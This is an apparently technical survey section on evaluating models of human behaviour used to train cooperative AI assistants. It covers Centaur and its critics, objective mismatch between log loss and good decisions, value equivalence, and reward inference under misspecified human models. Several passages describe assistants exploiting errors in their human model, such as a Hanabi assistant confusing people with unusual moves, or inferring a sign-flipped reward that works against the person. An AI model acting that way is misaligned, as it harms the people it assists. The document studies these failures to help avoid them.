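When a full rollout goes wrong, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the cause was the model of the person, the partner or an early accident. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) therefore tested simulated shoppers from points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through real conversations, giving the simulator the real history each time and asking only for the next turn. A sensible compromise is to start the model of the person from recorded situations and run it for 1, 10 and 50 steps. The length at which the behavior stops looking human shows how far the model can go without correction.

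### Centaur and its critics

Much of the recent argument about prediction and generation concerns Centaur, a language model trained on choices from psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained the model on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama, the language model it was built from, and 0.56 for specialized cognitive models. Centaur also predicted well when the experiments changed. On a version of a familiar task with a third option added, its log loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialized model. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

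In these tests, Centaur received each participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also fed the model its own responses, which they considered a much stronger test. One simulation used the horizon task, in which people choose between two options of uncertain value and have either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option is more worthwhile with six choices left because people have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another task, its simulated participants covered the same range of learning styles as the human ones.

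Namazova and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their version of the reversal task, one option paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when generating choices itself, it adapted more weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama's behavior reversed more clearly. On the horizon task, Centaur predicted about as well as a specialized model but failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it did worse than a specialized model at both prediction and generation.

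The reversal result is weaker evidence about people than it looks. Namazova and colleagues had Centaur predict choices simulated by a simple learning model, not choices made by human participants. They also used a Llama trained to follow instructions, whereas Centaur was built from the version without that training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from human choices. The horizon task did use human data, and there the two groups contradict each other, but they used different measures. Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues plotted the share of optimal choices on each trial. A model can match people on one measure but not on another, which is a good reason to choose the comparisons before running the model.

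Other critics asked whether Centaur uses the task at all. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in people's past choices. Centaur beat specialized models even with no task in the prompt, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the past choices were missing. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. It still beat the specialized models on two of the tasks when given only the past choices, and on all four when the instructions were missing or when it was given a false instruction to always answer J. It did best with the original text, so it made some use of the task.

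Liu and Ding's interpretation of the false-instruction result, that Centaur doesn't understand instructions, seems too strong. The prompt still contained the participant's real choices, which were not all J, so a good predictor should have expected the participant to keep ignoring the instruction. The result with only past choices is harder to dismiss, because it shows how much a model can improve its predictions using the sequence of choices alone.

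Using the sequence isn't necessarily a mistake either. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) points out that people may repeat a choice because it has paid off, because they tend to repeat themselves, or both. These explanations give similar predictions until the payoffs change, when only the first predicts that the person will switch. Oh and Gobet tested their smaller models with the order of trials shuffled. Shuffling made a difference where people's earlier responses determined what came next, but not where the trials were independent, so the models relied on the order only where it carried information. These tests again covered only one-step prediction, so they can't settle how Centaur behaves on its own.

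For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked the team that published Centaur in *Nature* about Liu and Ding's findings, but had received no reply by publication. The closest thing to a reply is *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes three of Centaur's authors and one of Namazova's co-authors. *Sparks* accepts that Centaur departs from human behavior in places, but argues that it can still be useful. An automated system proposed theories of how people choose between products, with Centaur answering in place of participants. The two resulting theories then predicted choices in ten human experiments with mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two standard rules of thumb. Theories that the system found with real participants had errors of 0.018, but they had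 an advantage because they were developed on the same ten experiments.

Their explanation is that the simulator only has to be right about the differences between competing theories. They also note that the task suited Centaur because each choice was independent of the last, nobody received feedback, and the experiments were close to ones in its training data. A partner for training an assistant faces the opposite of all three conditions, so this defense doesn't apply there.

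### Situations that the assistant creates

A model could pass every rollout test with human partners and still fail when run alongside an assistant. If the recordings show only pairs of people who make way for each other, they contain little about what a person does when a partner refuses to move. Psychology experiments largely avoid this problem because their events often follow a fixed schedule. In the card-sorting test in *S1CogBench*, for example, the rule changes at set times whatever the model does. An assistant reacts to the person, and every change to the assistant can lead people into situations that the recordings don't cover.

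One measurement suggests the effect can be small. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in Minecraft, alone in half of the 18 episodes and with help from an experienced player in the other half. On the episodes with help, a clone trained only on people building alone had a log loss of 2.15, a clone trained on the episodes with help had 2.06, and a clone trained on both kinds had 1.99. But the helper was a skilled human, whose behavior the builders probably found easy to understand, and a half-trained AI that blocks doorways could produce a much larger gap.

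A developer can check the model directly by recording people working with the assistant and scoring the model's predictions on those recordings. Carroll and colleagues did this after their games with real people and found that their clones predicted the players decently on average, far better than the self-play agents did. They also suggest training on such recordings. The developer trains a human model, trains an assistant with it, records people working with that assistant, and retrains the model on the old and new recordings together. The cycle has to repeat because the next assistant will behave differently.

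Each round also tests the model if the evaluator scores the old model on the new recordings before retraining it. If its log loss is about the same as in the previous round, relative to what is attainable, the assistant has stopped leading people into situations that the model's training data didn't cover. The cycle is hard to run because reinforcement learning may need millions of steps with a partner, while people can supply only a few games per version of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues proposed the cycle as future work and did not try it.

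### People who learn

Retraining corrects the model's predictions of how people respond to an assistant on average, but not of how their responses change over time. For example, Carroll and colleagues noticed that the self-play agents in Cramped Room kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it. People learned this during the game and stayed out of the way.

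A model whose only input is the current state can't represent a person learning from an assistant's behavior, because it gives the same probabilities every time the state recurs. Suppose a person steps aside with probability 0.1 the first time an assistant pushes through a doorway, then 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and stays at 0.9 from then on. Over the first five meetings, such a model does best by predicting 0.5 each time. Its average log loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.513 for a model that tracks the learning. Its prediction that the person will step aside 2.5 times in total matches the expected number. Over 50 meetings, however, it predicts 25 times, while the expected number is about 43.

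An assistant trained with the fixed model never learns that people will get used to its consistent habits. Carroll and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their assistant could not learn to take advantage of people's adaptability. Adaptation can also make a bad assistant look better than it is, since people who work around its faults raise its score.

Giving the model the history of the episode is necessary but not sufficient. The Boltzmann policy distribution uses the history but assumes that people never change their policy, so it would treat the growing tendency to step aside as better evidence about a fixed habit. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could represent the change, and so could an explicit model of how people learn. Either one needs recordings of the same person with the same assistant that are long enough to contain the learning.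 If the assistant changes between sessions, the person has to start learning again, and the model must distinguish the change of assistant from the person's learning.

A simple check is to plot the model's log loss against the time a person has spent with the assistant. If the loss rises, the person's behavior is probably moving away from what the model learned. The evaluator can also compare early and late play in the rollouts to see whether the simulated person improves at roughly the human rate.

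## How a better predictor can make a worse assistant

If a model predicted people perfectly in every situation an assistant could bring about, training the assistant with it would be the same as training with people. A nearly perfect model is almost as good, and a short calculation shows how close to perfect it has to be. This result supports using log loss in principle, but it guarantees very little at the scores real models reach.

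### What a low log loss guarantees

Suppose an episode lasts $T$ steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting in full, so the return is between 0 and $T$. Take one particular assistant. Let $P$ be the distribution of whole episodes when it works with a person, and $Q$ the distribution when it works with the human model. The probability of an episode is a product over its steps, and each step contributes the probabilities of the person's action, the assistant's action and the state that follows. Only the person's part differs between $P$ and $Q$, so everything else cancels in their ratio:

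$$\log\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(a_t \mid h_t)}{p(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the episode, $q$ gives the person's true action probabilities, $p$ gives the model's, and $h_t$ is everything that has happened before the person acts at step $t$. Averaging both sides over episodes with the person gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_P\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid h_t) \parallel p(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right] = Te$$

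where $e$ is the model's average excess log loss per step, meaning the amount above the best attainable. Because the average is over $P$, the evaluator has to measure $e$ while the person works with this assistant.

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probability of any event differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)/2}$. The return is never below 0 or above $T$, so its expected value differs by at most $T$ times as much:

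$$\left|J(q, \pi_R) - J(p, \pi_R)\right| \le T\sqrt{\frac{Te}{2}}$$

This limits how wrong the model can be about the return of one assistant. A developer also wants to know how much the person loses when the assistant is a best response to the model instead of to the person. Call these two assistants $\pi_p$ and $\pi_q$. The loss splits into three differences:

$$J(q,\pi_q) - J(q,\pi_p) = \big[J(q,\pi_q) - J(p,\pi_q)\big] + \big[J(p,\pi_q) - J(p,\pi_p)\big] + \big[J(p,\pi_p) - J(q,\pi_p)\big]$$

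The middle bracket is never positive, because no assistant does better with the model than $\pi_p$. The inequality above limits the other two, so

$$J(q,\pi_q) - J(q,\pi_p) \le T\sqrt{\frac{Te_q}{2}} + T\sqrt{\frac{Te_p}{2}}$$

where $e_q$ is the excess log loss while the person works with the ideal assistant, and $e_p$ is the excess while the person works with the chosen one. A developer can estimate $e_p$ by recording people with the finished assistant. Nobody can measure $e_q$, because nobody has the ideal assistant. This matters in practice. If the model wrongly predicts that people will ignore some helpful action, training steers the assistant away from that action, and recordings of people with the assistant will never reveal the mistake.

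For an Overcooked game of 400 steps and an excess log loss of 0.01, $\sqrt{Te/2}$ is 1.41. The two returns could therefore differ by 141 percent of the maximum, so the bound sets no limit. At an excess of 0.0001, they can differ by 14 percent of the maximum, and the loss from training with the wrong model can reach 28 percent. Even the small gap between Oh and Gobet's best and worst models on new participants was 0.028, larger than both of these excess losses.

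The bound overstates the error of most models, but no tighter bound is possible from the average excess log loss alone. Suppose a person's first choice decides whether all 400 steps earn 1 or all earn 0. The person makes the good choice 64 percent of the time, the model gives it a probability of 50 percent, and the model predicts the other 399 steps perfectly. The model's average excess log loss is 0.0001, and its estimate of the expected return is off by 14 percent of the maximum, the largest error the bound allows.

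### Two examples with doors

An assistant follows a person around a building. On 90 percent of steps, the person does something routine that doesn't concern the assistant. On the other 10 percent, the person is heading for either the left or the right door, and the assistant has to choose which one to open before they arrive. On routine steps, people have two possible actions and take the usual one 90 percent of the time. On door steps, they go left 70 percent of the time.

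| | Perfect model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the usual routine action | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Probability of going left | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Log loss | 0.354 | 0.372 | 0.419 |
| Action accuracy | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| Doors the assistant opens correctly | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Model A has the lower log loss. Measured against a uniform guess, its completeness is 95 percent and model B's is 81 percent. But an assistant that relies on model A always opens the right-hand door and succeeds 30 percent of the time, while one that relies on model B succeeds 70 percent of the time. Model A's probabilities for the doors are far worse, but doors are too small a share of the steps to outweigh its advantage on the routine ones. Doors would have to make up about 28 percent of steps before model B had the lower log loss.

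Accuracy ranks model B first here, because model A's most probable action at a door is the wrong one. But accuracy fails in other cases. Suppose opening the left door early gains 1 point if the person goes left and loses 5 if they don't, while waiting gains nothing. At the true probability of 0.7, opening early is worth $0.7 - 5 \times 0.3 = -0.8$ points on average, so the assistant should wait. Under a model that gives 0.95 to the left door, the same action appears to be worth $0.95 - 5 \times 0.05 = +0.70$, so the assistant opens the door early every time and loses 0.8 points on average. Yet this model has the same accuracy as one with the true probabilities, since both predict "left".

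Log loss does separate these two models (0.935 against 0.611). But the decision depends only on whether the model's probability is above or below 5/6, the break-even point for opening early, and neither score reflects where that point is.

### Why the scores come apart

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name. Developers train a model to predict well and then use it to choose actions, but good predictions do not guarantee good actions. The paper's models predicted how a cart with a pole balanced on it, or a simulated running robot, responds to a control signal, rather than how people behave. Among 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of the robot, those that better fitted recordings of expert control tended to lead to more reward when used to choose actions. The trend broke down on recordings that covered a much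 wider range of situations. Log loss was therefore most informative when the test data came from situations that mattered to the task.

The door examples show two causes. Model A's errors were concentrated at the doors, the only place where the assistant had a decision to make. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) isolated this effect in a small grid world, where a planner had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing each state, such as the position of a wandering distractor, were irrelevant to the task. The researchers added noise to a perfect model, mostly to either the irrelevant numbers or the relevant ones. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1 percent of each other, but the planner succeeded 97 percent of the time with one and 37 percent with the other.

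An assistant also has to compare its own options, so a model most needs to predict the differences between them correctly. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) tested this with models of physical tasks. For 300 candidate action sequences from each starting point, it split the model's prediction error into a part shared by all the candidates and a part that varied between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the varying part improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared part. This isn't a general rule, since correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks in a separate experiment with another model. Similarly, a model of human behavior needs to predict how people will respond when the assistant does something different. If the model slightly underestimates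 people's speed whatever the assistant does, the assistant may choose just as well as it would with an accurate model. But if the model doesn't predict that people speed up when someone hands them a dish, the assistant may never learn to hand over dishes.

The model that gave 0.95 to the left door is an example of the other cause, false confidence. Carroll and colleagues' planning agents took this to an extreme by treating the human model's most probable action as certain. A planner did well with an exact model of its test partner, but it could do much worse with a clone fitted to other games, because the players got stuck. A planner that gave some probability to the partner's other actions might have found a way out.

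Third, the assistant may depend on situations missing from the data. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. The model never learned that someone who picks up the key is then carrying it. Its average error was small because pickups are rare, but it predicted that every plan that relied on opening the door would fail, and the planner succeeded 0 percent of the time. Recordings of people can have the same gap, especially where an assistant creates situations that human partners never did.

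Finally, training an assistant means searching for the actions that the model scores highest, and these tend to be actions it overrates. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The action that looks best will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average. Adding options or searching more thoroughly makes the overestimate larger. The Hanabi assistant that confused people with unusual moves had found errors of this kind in its human model.

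*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) shows the effect directly in models of physical tasks. Its experiments set the outcome of a recorded movement as the goal, then searched for an action that the model rated as better than the one actually taken. The search found such actions close to the original, but carrying them out could end farther from the goal. Lambert and colleagues instead searched over models, adjusting the last layer of one cart model, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make control worse without making prediction worse. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's fit to the recordings slightly improved.

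Most of this evidence comes from models of physical systems, where the effect is easier to isolate than in models of people. Behavior cloning aims for the lowest log loss, but Laidlaw and colleagues reported that the human models that led to the best assistants in Minecraft combined cloning with search. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, made a broader comparison of eight models of highway drivers and six of people handing over an object. They trained a robot with each model, tested it with versions of all the models fitted to separate recordings, and found that none of the common measures of realism they checked reliably identified the best training partner. In the handover task, the model that scored best on Fréchet distance, which compares the overall distributions of simulated and recorded behavior, was the worst partner in every setting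 they tried. On the highway, the model that scored best on this measure ranged from the best partner to nearly the worst, depending on how they summarized the vehicles' movements.

These measures aren't log loss, every test partner was simulated, and each robot had only three training runs. Even so, it is surprising that a robot trained with a standard rule-based model of drivers scored 26.9 when tested with that same type of model, while robots trained with five other models all did better. No robot can beat a true best response, so the training probably hadn't found one, though the training and test versions of the model also differed slightly. Three of the five other models were learned from data and crashed in 45 to 63 percent of their simulated runs, which is very unrealistic. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such partners gave the robot harder practice, although drivers who moved at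 random made poor partners.

The bound above assumed perfect training. If the trained assistant falls $\delta$ short of the best response to the model, the middle bracket can be as large as $\delta$, so the person can lose up to $\delta$ more. A model that predicts people slightly worse but is easier to learn from can therefore be the better choice.

### Errors that change no decision

A model can also be badly wrong at no cost. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, give a small game in which the assistant chooses A or B, its partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the points shown:

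| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the partner always plays E, while the model assigns a 99 percent probability to C and half a percent each to D and E. The model's accuracy is zero and its log loss is 5.3, far worse than the 1.1 a uniform guess would get. The assistant still makes the right choice, because A is the best response to both C and E.

Lauffer and colleagues call two partners equivalent if exactly the same assistant policies are best responses to both. An assistant can ignore differences between partners in the same equivalence class. In this game, it only needs to know whether the partner plays D less than half the time, more than half, or exactly half. The number of classes shows how much an assistant has to know about its partner in advance.

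Lauffer and colleagues worked out the classes for several short versions of Overcooked. In one, two cooks had to put a tomato in the pot and an onion exactly one step later, which gave two classes, depending on who took which vegetable. When the pot blocked the cooks' view of each other, there were six classes, because the cooks could no longer adjust to each other's timing and had to agree on it beforehand. So what a model needs to predict depends partly on what the assistant can see. They conclude that advance knowledge matters in Overcooked only when both players must commit at the same moment to plans that might not fit together. An evaluator could look for those moments in the recordings and score them separately.

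In an 11-step version of Coordination Ring, they found only a single class, so an assistant could watch its partner and respond optimally without knowing anything in advance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the collisions that Carroll and colleagues saw on the same layout, because the calculation covered only partners who play optimally, and people often don't. The calculation also shows only that a suitable response exists, not that self-play will find it.

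### Scoring predictions by their consequences

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to the steps that matter. If $w(h_t)$ is the weight of the situation at step $t$, the weighted log loss of an episode is

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_{t} w(h_t)\left[-\log p(a_t \mid h_t)\right]}{\sum_{t} w(h_t)}$$

In the first door example, model B overtakes model A once a door step counts about 3.6 times as much as a routine one. The weight must depend on the situation, not on what the person then does. With positive weights of this kind, a model still gets its best expected score in each situation by giving the true probabilities. If an evaluator instead counted double every step where people chose the right-hand door, because those are the steps the assistant fails to anticipate, the best expected score would go to a model that gives the left door 54 percent, although people choose it 70 percent of the time.

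A more direct score is the return lost, which is the expected return of the assistant's best action with the real person minus that of the action that looks best under the model. The next table applies this score to the second door example, with the right-hand door now available on the same terms. The last two columns give the average return lost per door for two penalties.

| Model's probability of left | Log loss | Action accuracy | Return lost if a wrong door costs 5 | Return lost if a wrong door costs 1 |
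|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.738 | 30% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | 70% | 0.8 | 0 |

When the penalty for a wrong door is 5 points, the model that gives 0.45 is as good as a perfect one, because its assistant waits. When the penalty is 1 point, that model's assistant opens the wrong door most of the time, while the overconfident model loses nothing. Only the penalty differs between the two columns. An evaluator who scored models by return lost would have to rescore them whenever the reward changed. The score also depends on the assistant, since one that could open a door instantly would wait to see where the person went and lose nothing with any of these models. The correct probabilities are safe in every case, which is a good reason to keep reporting ordinary log loss.

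Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on the task in their grid world. They took two models, each with noise on a different number that was irrelevant to the original task, and changed the task so that one of those numbers showed which of two goals was safe. The success rate on the original task had been 97 percent with either model. On the new task, it fell to 82 percent with the model that had noise on the now relevant number and stayed at 97 percent with the other.

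Return lost can also be hard to compute. In the door example, an evaluator can compute it from recordings because the person's destination doesn't depend on what the assistant does. But if people react to the assistant, the recordings don't show what would have happened after a different action. The evaluator then needs real people or a simulator with another human model in it.

The theory behind this approach is the idea of value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed for models of an environment. For an assistant, the person is part of the environment. Let $v(s')$ be the estimated worth of the next state $s'$. When the assistant takes action $a_R$ in state $s$, its estimated value under a human model $p$ is

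$$V_p(s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} p(a_H \mid s)\left[r(s, a_H, a_R) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result for every assistant policy and every function $v$ in some chosen set. They can still differ in how they divide probability among human actions with the same consequences. For example, if a person can reach the left door by walking along the wall or through the middle of the room, and the route doesn't matter for the assistant's task, the model only has to get the total probability of the two routes right.

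Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing log loss, can miss a model that would be exactly right for the task. This happens in the first door example, where model A has the lower log loss even though model B is exact about everything the reward depends on. In three small test problems, models fitted to give the right values led to better policies than models fitted by likelihood, especially when the researchers restricted the models' complexity. This is encouraging for models of people, because developers often have to keep them small when recordings are scarce.

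This approach again loses generality. With six possible actions, a human model has five free numbers in each state, since the probabilities must sum to 1. Requiring the model to value one assistant action correctly fixes one combination of these numbers, so five independent requirements determine all the probabilities. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that as the set of policies and value functions grows, the class of equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left. An assistant that must serve many purposes therefore needs a model that predicts people well in general.

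Training for values can go wrong even when the task is fixed. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a popular family of such training losses, including the one behind the game-playing program MuZero, does not always recover the correct model or values in its usual form, and it proposes corrections. In a simple example of how a loss of this type can fail, the left door is worth 1, the right door is worth 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of an outcome drawn from the model and the value of what the person did. If people go left 70 percent of the time and the model gives left a probability of $p$, the average loss is $0.7 - 0.4p$. That is 0.42 for the correct model and 0.30 for a model that is certain of "left", so training with this loss would produce the same false confidence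 that made the assistant open the door too early.

Training only on what looks relevant can also backfire. One of Wang and colleagues' learned models left out the six irrelevant numbers. It had the lowest error on the relevant ones, 0.011, but the planner succeeded with it only 4 percent of the time, because the model's own predictions soon led it into states unlike its training data. With extra weight on key pickups and door openings, the planner succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for equal weights, a difference within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues also tried to estimate from data which numbers mattered, but this failed, so someone who knew the task had to specify them.

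For these reasons, it seems safer to use consequences for testing than for training. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring error separately on the events that decide the outcome. An evaluator of a human model can do this by listing the assistant's main decisions before looking at any scores. In a kitchen, these might be who takes the next dish, who gives way in a corridor, and when to hand something over. Log loss on those steps still uses proper probabilities and doesn't require an exact reward. It would have shown model A's weakness at the doors, where its log loss was 0.795, compared with 0.611 for model B.

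## When the model is used to infer what people want

Scoring a human model by its consequences requires knowing what the person wants. Often the assistant doesn't know and has to infer it by running the model backwards with Bayes' rule. For two goals $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the rule is easiest to use as odds:

$$\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid \text{actions})}{P(\theta_2 \mid \text{actions})} = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \times \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_H(a_t \mid h_t, \theta_1)}{\pi_H(a_t \mid h_t, \theta_2)}$$

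where $h_t$ is the history before action $a_t$. When the unknown is a whole reward function, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

### A person with a habit

A person walks from their desk to the same room every morning, either the kitchen or the mail room. The corridor forks, and both branches lead to both rooms, but the left is the shorter way to the kitchen and the right is the shorter way to the mail room. The assistant sees the person only at the fork. The person is going to the kitchen but always turns right, perhaps to walk past a window.

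The assistant's model might assume that people err at random, taking the shorter way with 80 percent probability, independently each morning. A right turn is then four times as likely if the person wants the mail room as if they don't. Starting from even odds, the assistant is 80 percent sure of the mail room after one right turn and 99.9 percent sure after five (odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1), because it treats five turns produced by one habit as five independent pieces of evidence.

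In a model of consistent habit, 80 percent of people might instead always take the shorter way and 20 percent always take the longer one. The first right turn again makes the mail room 80 percent likely. After that, another right turn is certain whichever room the person wants, so the ratio for each later morning is 1 and the assistant's estimate stays at 80 percent.

Predictions of the next turn don't reveal the first assistant's mistake. It has settled on the mail room, so it predicts a right turn every morning and is correct every time. Log loss would favor the habit model, whose predicted probability of a right turn approaches 1, but even a perfect prediction is compatible with both rooms. A morning when the assistant knows the destination would help. If the person once said they were going to the kitchen and then turned right, an assistant using the habit model could infer that this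 person takes the detour, and its probability for the mail room would fall from 80 to 44 percent (0.8/1.8, if habits for the two rooms are independent). The same observation would not change the random-error model's estimate.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a general version of this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even with unlimited data, inference that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to identify the right optimal policies only if the person's most likely actions in every situation are the best ones for their true reward. Someone meets this condition if they take the detour one day in three, but not if they take it two days in three.

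### Opposite goals, identical behavior

A better human model can fix the detour, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that no model of behavior can remove. The paper splits a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behavior and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

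A perfect maximizer of $R$ and a perfect minimizer of $-R$ take exactly the same actions. The same trick works for an imperfect planner. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Changing the sign of both $\beta$ and the reward $R$ in a Boltzmann-rational model leaves $\exp(\beta G(\tau))$ unchanged. The original and sign-flipped models therefore have the same log loss on any possible recording of the person's behavior, but an assistant that maximized $-R$ would work against the person.

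Other pairs of planner and reward fit the person's behavior just as well. The reward could be zero everywhere, and the planner could produce the same behavior regardless. Or the person could be a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for whatever they do, which would mean they want every slip and bad habit. Without an assumption about the planner, any reward function fits, so whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest loss possible.

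Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The negated pair needs only two extra minus signs. The trivial pairs need little more than a description of the behavior, and any pair that fits must be able to produce that behavior too. A sensible pair, they argue, needs a lot more, because it has to specify which behavior is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair for these people has to include the size of each such bias.

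This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. Human behavior is complicated, so a sensible pair can be complicated too and still be the shortest way to produce it. If so, the trivial pairs would be slightly longer, because they have to contain a description of that behavior. The same reasoning would also seem to make simplicity useless in physics, since a "law of physics" that merely lists every event fits the evidence as well as the real laws do, but few people draw that conclusion. The comparison isn't exact, though, because a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, while an assistant that could predict every action would still not know what to help people achieve.

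The negated pair is harder to dismiss. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so if the minus signs add 10 bits, it favors the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the number of bits added depends on the programming language, and no observation of behavior could correct a bad choice of language.

So developers need assumptions beyond the behavior itself to choose between explanations that fit it equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting well. Developers make one whenever they require $\beta$ to be positive, which assumes that people tend toward what they want and not away from it. Asking people about their goals also helps, but developers must then assume that people know their goals and report them honestly.

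Another option is to examine how the person reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to flatter him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning would show which explanation is true. However, someone would have to know what each step of that reasoning stood for, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

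### From model error to reward error

Even if people are broadly trying to get what they want, the human model will never be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much its errors affect the inferred reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They described the reward by one or more numbers $\theta$ and inferred the values that gave the model the lowest log loss on the recordings.

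Hong and colleagues construct a worst case that applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and to any human model and any recording. They describe a hypothetical person whose action probabilities are as close to the model's as one likes in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible. This person has narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded actions, but only if their reward is the true one. The spikes contain almost no probability in total, so the model looks accurate, but they determine which reward best explains the recording. Nobody favors steering at 31.2 degrees while avoiding 31.1 and 31.3, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

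They also give a condition that limits the damage, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward moves away from the value that best explains an action, the model's log loss on that action must rise at least as steeply as a parabola whose curvature is a constant $c$. With unlimited data, the inferred reward $\tilde\theta$ and the true reward $\theta^*$ then satisfy

$$\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2e}{c}$$

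where $e$ is the model's average excess log loss when it is given the true reward. To see why, let $L(\theta)$ be the model's log loss when it is given the reward $\theta$. $L(\theta^*)$ is $e$ above the best attainable loss, and $L(\tilde\theta)$ cannot be below the best attainable, so the two differ by at most $e$. Since $\tilde\theta$ is the lowest point of the curve, the condition makes the same difference at least $\frac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2$.

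If $e$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 1, the inferred reward is within 0.2 of the truth. If people's actions barely depend on the reward and $c$ is only 0.01, the inferred reward is only guaranteed to be within 2 of the truth, which is useless for a reward known to lie between 0 and 1. The condition can also fail outright. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of rewards. An evaluator can measure $e$ only on recordings where the true reward is known, because a model can also predict well with the wrong reward.

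The experiments were more encouraging. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In the grid worlds, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 points and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava along the way. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or had not finished learning.

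Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a behavior clone on their games. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Using the clone as the demonstrator, the researchers started from a model of near-perfect play and gradually mixed in more of the clone. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the model improved. However, the demonstrator was the clone rather than a person, and the model improved by becoming more like the policy that had produced the data. Of two different human models, the one with better log loss could still lead to less accurate inferences about goals.

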